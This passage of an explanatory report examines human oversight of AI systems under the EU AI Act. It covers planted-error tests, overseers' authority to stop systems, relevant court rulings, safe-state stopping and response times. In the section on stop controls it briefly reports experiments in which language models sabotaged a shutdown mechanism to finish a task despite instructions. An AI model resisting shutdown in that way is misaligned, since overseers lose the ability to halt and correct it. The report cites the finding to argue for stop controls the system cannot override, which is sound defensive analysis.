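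The index also has a technical weakness. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional airport screeners inspect X-ray images under two instructions, one to decide as usual and one to flag bags more readily. A valid measure of ability should have stayed the same, but d′ fell when the screeners flagged more. The likely reason is that dangerous items vary more in how hard they are to recognise than harmless bags do, whereas d′ assumes equal variation. An alternative index, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for the difference:

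d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for correct outputs divided by the spread for faulty ones. With s = 1 the formula gives d′. Sterchi and colleagues advise looking at the raw rates first and then calculating the index with both s = 1 and s = 0.5. For the first and third overseers in the table, the index is 2.1 and 2.0 with s = 1, but 1.9 and 2.0 with s = 0.5. The order reverses, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is better at spotting errors. The advice comes from baggage screening, and the same values of s may not suit pumps or job applications.

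Neither index works if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. Someone who catches 59 out of 59 errors would then be counted as catching 99.2% of them.

### How many errors to plant

If overseers catch 170 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. If they catch 17 of 20, the rate is still 85%, but the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. A test with 20 errors can therefore identify very poor oversight, but it is too small to distinguish good oversight from mediocre oversight.

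An organisation that only wants to show that misses are rare can use fewer than 200 planted errors. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 59 errors in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so catching all 59 supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A test that allows for one miss needs 93 errors. The organisation has to choose between these designs in advance, because adding errors after a miss until the figures look right would make the stated confidence false.

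The recruiter at the hotel group reads about 50 applications per vacancy, including the random sample. At one planted error per vacancy, testing the recruiter on 59 errors would take 59 vacancies. That is feasible for an employer with 2,000 staff, but probably not for a small firm.

Pooling several people's results builds a large sample faster but can hide a serious weakness. Suppose six operators each face ten planted errors, and five catch all of them while the sixth catches none. The control room's overall catch rate is 83%, which looks respectable, but the network has no effective overseer whenever the sixth operator is on duty. Ten errors per person are too few to rank the operators, but enough to identify someone who misses all ten.

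These calculations apply only to errors like the planted ones. A perfect score doesn't show whether an operator would notice the pump software failing in a way that nobody put on the list.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this. Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

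People miss rare targets mainly because they are reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible results were unavailable. Few studies used targets rarer than 1 in 100, although a good AI system may well fail less often than that.

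If a system is wrong once in 100 outputs and the tester plants enough errors to raise the error rate to one in ten, the overseer comes to expect errors and reports them more readily. The measured catch rate is therefore higher than the catch rate in ordinary work. Keeping planted errors as rare as real ones avoids this problem, but at a rate of 1% the organisation would need 20,000 outputs to test 200 errors.

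The alternative is to plant errors permanently, so that the higher frequency becomes the normal one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this improves oversight as well as measuring it. Students searched displays of letters for a target that was present in one display out of ten. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. Detection improved in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

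But when students looked for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. If the hotel group plants only applications with misread dates, its recruiter may become good at finding misread dates but no better at noticing unfair scores for career gaps. The planted errors should cover every kind of failure that matters, and the mix should change over time.

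Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every decision, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only after the planted cases. An employer should likewise tell overseers which planted errors they caught or missed, without giving feedback on each correct output they accepted.

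Planted errors do not cure inattention, however. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as detection. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Where an organisation can afford a second overseer, planted errors are a way to check both overseers, but a poor reason not to hire the second.

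### False threats at the airport

Airports have used this method for years. Threat image projection places a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that does not exist. EU law regulates the practice in detail in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, available on EUR-Lex. In its original wording, which the EU has since amended, the regulation contains most of the features that an oversight test would need:

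- The screener must get no sign that a false image is coming.
- A message afterwards tells the screener whether there was a false threat, including when the screener missed it.
- The operator of the system can set how often false threats appear, and only authorised people can manage it.
- Each screener logs in individually, and the system can store individual results for at least 12 months.
- The national authority monitors whether the images are realistic and up to date.

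Airports can also use the system for screeners' mandatory continuing training, for which the regulation requires a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different threat articles. Screeners must renew their certification at least every three years by passing a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work.

Published catch rates are fairly high. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. But these figures probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's false images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some images showed a bomb that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a gun lying openly on a small purse, where no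 attacker would put it.

Other tests give lower figures. In a simulated inspection by Sterchi and colleagues, 122 screeners caught 70% of the prohibited items and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the range is a good reason not to treat a score on planted errors as the true catch rate. The score is more reliable for comparing people or tracking changes. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners who do well on false threats also do well in a certification test.

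### Deception, monitoring and gaming

An employer can answer staff who may see planted errors as deception by telling overseers that the errors exist, why it uses them and what happens to the results, and by revealing each one straight after the decision. Airport screeners work under these conditions. The test still works because only the timing has to be a surprise. An employer that kept the whole programme secret would gain little, because overseers would discover it with the first piece of feedback, and it would lose their trust.

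Worker monitoring law is a more serious constraint. Results linked to a named employee are personal data under the GDPR, so the employer needs a lawful basis, must inform staff and may keep only the data it needs. Member states can add stricter rules for employment. In Germany, for example, a works council has a co-determination right over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The aviation regulation applies only to aviation security, so a hotel group cannot rely on it to store individual scores. An AI tool that the group used to evaluate its recruiters' performance could also be high-risk under Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers.

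The employer can avoid much of this conflict by reporting results to management for the whole team and using individual results only for feedback and training. It cannot ignore individual results completely, since Article 26(2) requires each assigned overseer to be competent. At many airports, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Retraining is more sensible than punishment, especially when a low score may reflect a bad display or an excessive workload.

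Overseers can also game the test, and bonuses for high test scores would make this worse. Overriding everything suspicious would show up in the false override rate, but learning what planted errors look like is harder to detect. If all the invented applicants have the same CV layout, the recruiter can find them without judging the scores, just as some screeners recognise false threats by their artificial appearance. The hotel group can check for this by asking a recruiter from another team to pick out the invented applications from a mixed pile. If that person does better than chance, the group needs more realistic ones.

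### When nobody knows the right answer

There may be no correct ranking of 400 applicants, whereas a bag either contains a gun or does not. Langer and colleagues add that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. An employer that plants "unfair" rankings might therefore only measure whether the recruiter shares its idea of fairness.

The objection applies to some parts of recruitment more than others. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide the process into five stages. The software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides. The first stage usually has a right answer. If the CV shows twelve years of experience and the software records two, that is a mistake under any theory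 of fairness.

The hotel group can plant an error in the scores without knowing the correct score, by making two scores inconsistent. It can create two applications that differ only in a period of parental leave and give one a much lower score. The gap is an error provided the group has decided beforehand that such leave should not count against an applicant. The recruiter should see the applications at different times, because seeing them together would make the error obvious.

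For the final judgement, the group could ask several experienced recruiters to assess the planted cases independently and keep only the cases they agree on. This gives a usable answer but removes the borderline cases, where oversight is most difficult. A catch rate in hiring therefore measures how well recruiters detect clear mistakes but does not show whether they choose fairly between two good candidates.

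Even a high catch rate applies only to the applications that the recruiter opens. Airports avoid this gap. Their software may clear harmless bags automatically, but the regulation forbids it from clearing an image with a planted threat, so a person sees every planted threat. At the hotel group, the random sample covers 20 of the 370 applications below the top 30, or 5.4%. If the recruiter recognises 80% of the wrong scores in that sample, she catches only about 4% of all the wrong scores below the top 30. To help the other applicants, she has to recognise the pattern in the errors and get the system corrected.

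## Authority: whether the overseer may, can and will stop the system

An organisation should ask separately whether its overseer *may* stop the system without asking anyone, *can* stop it, and *will* stop it, because the obstacles to each need different remedies. Suppose a recruiter has worked out that the ranking marks down career gaps. Her employer may never have given her permission to switch it off. The software may have no control for doing so, or may offer one only to the IT department. Even with permission and a control, she may hold back because her manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday.

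Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support, but the Act defines neither. Authority has to include permission to do what Article 14(4) requires the provider to make possible, such as overriding an output or stopping the system. The meaning of support is less clear. It could mean only enough colleagues, time and technical help, or it could also mean that managers back an overseer who stops the system unnecessarily. No court has yet decided between these readings, but the wider one suits the purpose of oversight better, because an overseer who expects punishment for a mistaken stop will not use the power freely.

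### May: a written mandate

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked to prove an overseer's authority tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but the water company's night operator cannot learn from it whether she may halt the pump software at 3 a.m. on her own judgement. If anything, it suggests that she should ring her manager first.

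Oil refineries offer a better model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the rule California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. US federal law had given ordinary employees only a right to refuse work they reasonably believed could kill or seriously injure them. The person who first notices a leak is often not the one who knows how to shut the unit down, and California's rule gives each of them a defined power.

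The water company could put its own rule on a single page:

- The operator on shift may halt the pump software at any time without asking anyone.
- A reasonable suspicion of a fault is enough, and she does not need to know the cause.
- She tells the duty manager after the halt, not before it.
- The duty manager and a pump engineer decide together when the software may take control again.
- The company will not discipline her, or mark her down, for a stop made in good faith.

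The hotel group's version needs one more line, because a fault in the ranking affects every hotel but the recruiter handles only some of the vacancies. The group could let her switch the ranking off for her own vacancies and give her the name of someone who must decide about the rest by the next working day.

### The test that data protection law already uses

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under EU guidelines revised in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the guidelines as requiring that human involvement be more than "a token gesture" and come from someone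 with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

The AEPD turns this into a set of checks. It uses "competence" for the power to alter the outcome, which the AI Act calls authority. In one of its examples, a prison officer handles a parole file containing a computer's prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence adds no human involvement. The AEPD also looks for pressure on reviewers, such as a cap on how many automated decisions they may dispute, or harm to those who dispute them. It also checks whether the procedure and the software let the reviewer step in before the decision takes effect. These checks cover permission, means and willingness, although the AEPD does not group them that way.

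The leading ruling on Article 22 is the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind it, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a number and that its customers took the decisions, because in practice a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, as the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch explains. The Court left the German court to decide whether an exception in national law allowed such scoring.

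On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal against Uber, which had closed their accounts after its software picked up signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the signs and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument. It found that Uber had failed to explain what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and concluded that their part was not much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to give affected drivers information about the automated decisions.

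### How far the rulings carry over

Neither ruling interprets the AI Act, and their reach is limited. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it does not cover settings such as pump speeds. It also makes a decision that fails the test unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, whereas the AI Act allows high-risk systems to make decisions and requires someone to oversee them.

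The rulings are still useful as a minimum. Someone with no power to change a decision fails the data protection test, and it is hard to see how that person could have the "necessary authority" under Article 26(2). But passing the test does not establish that authority. A recruiter may choose freely among the applicants she reads, which is real human involvement in those decisions, yet have no means of switching off the ranking.

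Both courts also considered what people actually did, beyond the formal arrangement. Uber's reviewers presumably had permission to leave an account open, but the company could not show that their review made a difference. An employer that expects to defend its oversight should therefore keep examples of overseers changing outcomes, along with the document that authorises them to do so.

The case law raises a more immediate problem for the hotel group because the GDPR applies now, not from December 2027. Its recital 71 gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If the recruiter opens only the top 30 of 400 applications and a random sample of 20, the ranking alone has in effect rejected the other 350. The group could argue that a human chose the cut-off and could have opened any file, but this looks weak after SCHUFA and Uber because nobody opened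 those applicants' files. Neither court dealt with a ranked list, however, so the point remains open.

### Can: overriding, stopping and suspending

An overseer needs different controls for different interventions. Overriding means disregarding or changing one output, and stopping means interrupting the running system. Suspending, which is an organisational decision rather than a system control, means taking the system out of use because it may present a risk.

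| | Water company | Hotel group | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Override** | Operator sets one pump's speed by hand | Recruiter invites a candidate ranked 200th | The system may repeat the error a minute later |
| **Stop** | Operator halts the software and runs the pumps by hand | Recruiter switches the ranking off for her vacancy | Someone may restart it before anyone has found the cause |
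| **Suspension** | Company keeps the software off until it has dealt with the risk | Group stops ranking applicants in all its hotels | Earlier outputs may already have done harm |

The permissions can easily come apart. A recruiter's account may let her edit a score while only an administrator can switch the ranking off. She will then correct the scores she happens to notice, and the rest will stay wrong. It helps to fix in advance how many overrides with the same cause should lead to a stop, for example three in a week. Suspension needs someone with authority over the whole organisation, and the overseer needs a way to reach that person. (The legal trigger for suspension is a separate matter.)

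A control labelled "stop" may also not stop the system. Perez describes an incident in 2013 at Holland Park station on the London Underground, where a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. On modern trains the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. A "stop" button in the pump software could likewise only send a request to the provider's help desk. The operator needs to know whether the button stops the software or only sends a request, and the screen should confirm when the software has stopped controlling the pumps.

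The stop control should not depend on the system it is meant to halt. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that someone had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI system may also interfere with the control itself. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some in up to 97% of runs, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The experiments were artificial, and pump-control software need not contain a language model at all. But if a recruitment tool does contain one, the stop control should withdraw the tool's access to the applications rather than rely on someone typing "stop" into it.

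If the ranking software runs in the cloud, the recruiter's switch may only hide the scores on her screen while the provider's servers keep scoring new applications. Hotel managers will also still have the lists they downloaded last week.

### Halting in a safe state

The AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which a system must come to a halt under Article 14(4)(e). The ranking system is in a safe state once people stop acting on its scores. A safe state is harder to define for pumps, because the water network can be in danger even when the software is off.

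Stopping a system can kill people even when it looks sensible. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, and air brakes were helping to hold the train. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters cut its fuel supply and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, following railway instructions. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the air leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

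Cutting the power at a waterworks can be just as wrong, because abruptly stopping the pumps causes the same pressure surges and drops that the software is meant to prevent.

The machinery safety standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | For a machine | The nearest equivalent for the pumps |
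|---|---|---|
| **0** | Remove power at once | Cut power to the pumps, with the risk of a pressure surge |
| **1** | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Slow the pumps gradually, then switch them off. This avoids the surge, but the supply fails once the reservoirs run low |
| **2** | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Bring the pumps to a preset speed, take control away from the software and keep the power on for manual operation |

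The last row uses category 2 loosely, because a machine in a category 2 stop stands still, while here the pumps keep turning. Machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine at rest is safe, and ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A water company that copied that rule would have only the two kinds of stop that cut off its customers' water.

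The company can borrow the method of specifying in advance what happens to the power, in what order, and where the process ends up. For the preset speed, a fixed value that engineers have tested for each time of day is safer than having each pump hold the last command it received, provided that a simple controller outside the AI system applies the value until the operator takes over. Holding the last command is the easiest option to program, but if that command was faulty, the pump will keep following it after the halt.

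A good safe state also makes it easier to authorise people to stop the system. The company can let any operator press the stop button if a needless press only switches the pumps to a tested preset, but it has good reason to restrict the button's use if a press cuts the power.

### What *The Law of Stop* proposes

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a system depends on institutions, though lawmakers treat it as a matter of installing a button. He asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator is easy to stop because anyone can see a trapped passenger and press the button. Stopping a chemical plant requires trained operators and a fixed sequence of steps. Stopping a train requires coordination because it affects the trains behind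 it. AI agents that act through several companies' servers are the hardest to stop, because halting one part may leave the rest running and the agent may work around the halt.

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam require stopping the running system. He criticises the AI Act for not settling who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The first criticism is slightly overstated, because Article 14(4)(e) refers to the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight, and Article 26(2) requires them to have authority. Together, these provisions suggest that the overseer may order a halt. He is right that the Act gives little or no guidance on the evidence needed or on when to restart.

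Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system. Someone could have stopped it in 340 of those cases but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but by his classification legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technical means in 126. For physical harm the proportions reversed, with technical means missing in 51 of 64 cases. Of the 241 systems that were stopped, a built-in technical mechanism stopped only 32. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers stopped the rest.

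These figures need some caution. The database collects things that went wrong, so it rarely includes quiet, successful stops. Two language models did most of the coding, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, which raises that total. "Authority" here means anybody's, including a court's, so the figures do not show how often an overseer inside a company lacked permission. For the water company, the relevant result is the one for physical harm, which suggests checking the control before refining the mandate.

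His proposals form two layers. The first is meant to make sure that a dangerous system can be stopped:

- Every firm that controls part of an AI agent's operation must keep the ability to stop its part, under an interruption plan agreed before the agent goes into use.
- A stop command must prove that it comes from someone entitled to give it, and the agent must have no say in whether to obey.
- Public authorities may order infrastructure firms, such as hosting companies, to interrupt an agent in an emergency. Each order gives reasons, expires after a short period and sets conditions for resuming.
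- Deployers get access to the provider's test documentation, and authorities must answer credible evidence from deployers with a reasoned decision.

The second layer assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment that an agent operates would need a marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide the public with a minimum service while their AI is off. The law would require a delay before certain irreversible actions, such as large payments, so that a person could still intervene. Essential records would have copies that the agent could not access.

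Much of this needs legislation, but a deployer can already get some of it by contract, including the interruption plan, the test documentation and the provider's duty to halt its own servers on request. The manual control for anyone present is more debatable. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters, and put up clear signs only after an escalator strangled a passenger. The risk from pranksters is small in a locked control room where a halt switches the system to a tested preset.

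### Will: why people leave the button alone

Perez's four questions do not cover whether the person wants to act, although this is decisive in one of his own examples. Pilots must abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable. They have the authority, the training and a plane that can do it, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that he cites. Most of the other landings presumably end well, so crews learn from them that continuing works.

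The figure was even lower in Poland's employment offices. From 2014, software used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the software was objective. A low override rate alone does not prove that the clerks were wrong to agree, but the software had little information about each person, and fear of superiors has nothing to do with accuracy. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

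A simple calculation shows how such fear affects the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the system really is faulty, *c* the cost of a needless stop and *h* the harm from failing to stop a real fault. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose a needless halt costs the water company €5,000 and a missed fault costs €495,000. The operator should stop the software whenever she thinks a fault is more than 1% likely. But she might weigh her own costs instead. If a needless halt would lose her a €1,000 bonus, and a missed fault would cost her the equivalent of only €2,000 because most of the blame would fall on the software, she will wait until a fault is more than 33% likely, even though she has permission and a working button to stop it sooner.

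The formula assumes that a stop prevents all the harm and that money can express that harm, which is crude for contaminated water. But it shows that an employer can lower the overseer's threshold for stopping the system by reducing what she personally loses from a needless stop or increasing what she loses by ignoring a fault. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that organisations penalise the person the Act requires them to have. She offers little evidence of how common this is, but an employer can easily discourage stops by accident, for example by setting a target of filling vacancies within 30 days.

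### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Penalizing inaction means blaming people for what they fail to stop. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, is the best-known warning against this. It describes how blame for an accident can land on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to deal with confusing information from automated systems and then took much of the public blame.

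The AI Act could produce the same result. An employer can name an overseer, train her and give her a screen that does not show the fault, then blame her when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the agency to do so.

People act more readily when they know the job is theirs. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

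Perez reports a case that supports this. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator, with the same button, trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, and the campaign may not have been the cause of the faster response.

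Both sides can cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber, which ran the tests, had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was not doing her job, but Uber had given her a long, monotonous task during which attention predictably fails.

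The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Elish objects to blame without control, while the experiments concern people who were able to act. An employer should therefore name one responsible person per shift, but only after checking that this person may and can stop the system. It should hold her responsible for ignoring clear signs of a fault, not for every fault she misses.

The Platform Work Directive protects overseers more strongly than the AI Act does. Under Article 10(2), available on EUR-Lex, people who oversee automated systems at companies such as Uber must have the authority to override automated decisions and must be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment when they carry out this role. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The directive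 does not cover hotels or waterworks. An employer could even argue that legislators deliberately left this protection out of the AI Act, since they wrote it into the directive in the same year. Copying the directive's wording on this protection into the overseer's mandate avoids that argument.

### The case for a second person's consent

Some organisations will want two people to agree before anyone halts a critical system, and they have good reasons. A needless halt, or a malicious one by an insider, can do harm, and at Lac-Mégantic a call to someone who understood the brakes might have saved the town. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but nothing in the Act requires a second person to agree to a stop.

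Requiring a second operator's consent can block more necessary stops than people expect. Suppose each of two operators would recognise a real fault and want to stop the software 80% of the time, and would wrongly want to stop it in 5% of normal situations. The figures below assume that the operators judge independently, although the judgements of two people looking at the same screen are not fully independent.

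| Rule | Stops a real fault | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 80% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either may stop it | 96% | 9.75% |

Requiring both operators to agree nearly eliminates needless stops, but it raises the share of missed faults to 36%, from 4% when either operator can act alone. It also adds the time needed to find the second person, who at the water company is asleep at home.

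The better arrangement lets one person put the system into its safe state but requires two to agree to anything dangerous or hard to undo, such as cutting power to the pumps, and to letting the software take control again. The US aviation regulator was similarly cautious about returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service. It grounded the planes in 2019 on preliminary evidence, within days of the second crash, but let them fly again only after specified corrections to every aircraft. Requiring a second person's consent before a halt may be justified where a needless halt would be dangerous however well the engineers design it. The deployer should then treat both people as overseers and make sure that both are always within reach, because an overseer who depends on an absent colleague does not have the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

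### Testing authority

An organisation can test all this in an afternoon's reading, a series of drills and a look through its personnel records.

First, an outsider reads the written mandate and asks each overseer separately what she may do without permission. If the mandate allows her to stop the system but she believes she must call the duty manager first, she lacks that authority in practice. The same is true if the duty manager believes that operators should always call first.

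The next test is an unannounced drill in which the overseer has to stop the system without approval. At the water company, the drill leader chooses a period of low demand, has a second crew ready to run the pumps by hand, and gives the operator a card that reads, "You suspect that the software is faulty. Act as you would." Using a card avoids putting false readings on the live screen. The leader then records whether the operator asks for permission, whether the control works from her own account, and whether the pumps settle at the preset speed. The time taken is a separate measurement. At the hotel group, the recruiter can work on an invented vacancy in which the system plainly marks candidates down for parental leave. This drill tests whether she switches the ranking off or only corrects the scores one by one.

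In a harder version, best run on the training copy of the control desk, a colleague playing the duty manager rings just as the operator is about to act and tells her to wait. Experiments with nurses suggest she may obey. In a 1966 study by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, and 21 set out to do it before an observer intervened. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and nurses who could talk to colleagues, 16 of 18 refused. Knowledge and the chance to consult colleagues seem to make it easier to resist, which is another argument against leaving one operator alone at night.

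Even if operators stop the software in ten drills out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so a few successes do not establish much. A single refusal to act is worth investigating straight away, starting with what the operator thought would happen to her if she stopped the software.

The last part is a review of what actually happened to people who stopped the system and turned out to be wrong. Someone outside their chain of command lists every stop and override of the past two years, marks the needless ones, and compares those overseers' appraisals, bonuses, shifts and contract renewals with their colleagues'. Formal warnings are easy to find, but it is harder to spot a contractor whose engagement ended a month after a needless halt, and colleagues will have noticed before the reviewer does. If the list contains no needless stops, operators have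 probably been waiting too long, because someone who ought to act on a 1% suspicion should be wrong fairly often.

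## Time: whether a person can act before the harm is done

An operator who has the authority, ability and willingness to stop the pump software may still stop it too late. The AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act, so any time limit has to follow from the requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks. Halting the software after a water main has burst may limit the flooding, but it does not prevent the burst. People can oversee the system effectively for a given kind of fault only if they can normally bring it to a safe state before the harm occurs. The European Commission used similar reasoning for stock exchanges, explaining in a recital to its rules for trading venues that real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds "in order to be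 effective".

### Response time and the intervention window

The condition can be written as a simple inequality:

detection + understanding + decision + approval + action + halt < intervention window

To prevent the harm, the response time must fit within the intervention window, which runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. The response time therefore starts before the alarm sounds and ends only when the system has reached its safe state, which may be some time after the operator presses the button.

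In the water company example, a stuck pressure sensor makes the software keep speeding up the pumps. The company's engineers calculate that an unprotected main could burst 15 minutes after the stuck reading first differs from those of neighbouring sensors. The figures below are invented and describe a slow but realistic response at night.

| Step | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
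| The alarm appears | 1 min | 1 min |
| The operator notices it | 2 min | 2 min |
| She works out what is wrong and decides to stop | 5 min | 5 min |
| She reaches the duty manager and gets approval | 6 min | – |
| She operates the stop control | 1 min | 1 min |
| The pumps settle at the preset speed | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **18 min** | **12 min** |

The approval step makes the company miss the window by three minutes, however competent the operator is. If she could stop the software on her own judgement, she would have three minutes to spare, which is a practical reason to give her that authority.

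The company can also give people more time to act. If a fixed limit on pump speed delayed the burst from 15 minutes to 25, even the 18-minute response would be fast enough. Engineers may find this easier than getting people to respond faster.

Detection time is the hardest to estimate, because some faults raise no alarm. If the operator compares neighbouring sensors every 30 minutes, such a fault will be present for 15 minutes on average, and up to 30, before she can notice it. That delay alone can take up all the time available to act. Gaube and colleagues note more generally that the time between a cue and the failure that follows limits what an overseer can do. Each fault on the company's list needs its own calculation, because low evening pressure in the hillside district leaves hours to act, while a burst main leaves minutes.

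At the hotel group, how long the recruiter has to act depends on what she can still undo. If the system ranks applicants on Monday and invitations go out on Thursday, she has three days to correct the list. After that, she can still invite a wrongly rejected applicant until someone else signs the contract.

### Why an average response is not enough

A control room that responds in 13 minutes on average can still often miss a 15-minute window. If its response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three minutes, about a quarter of its responses take longer than 15 minutes. To get 95% of them inside the window, the average would have to fall to about 10 minutes. Real response times usually include more very slow responses than a bell curve would have, which makes the average even more misleading.

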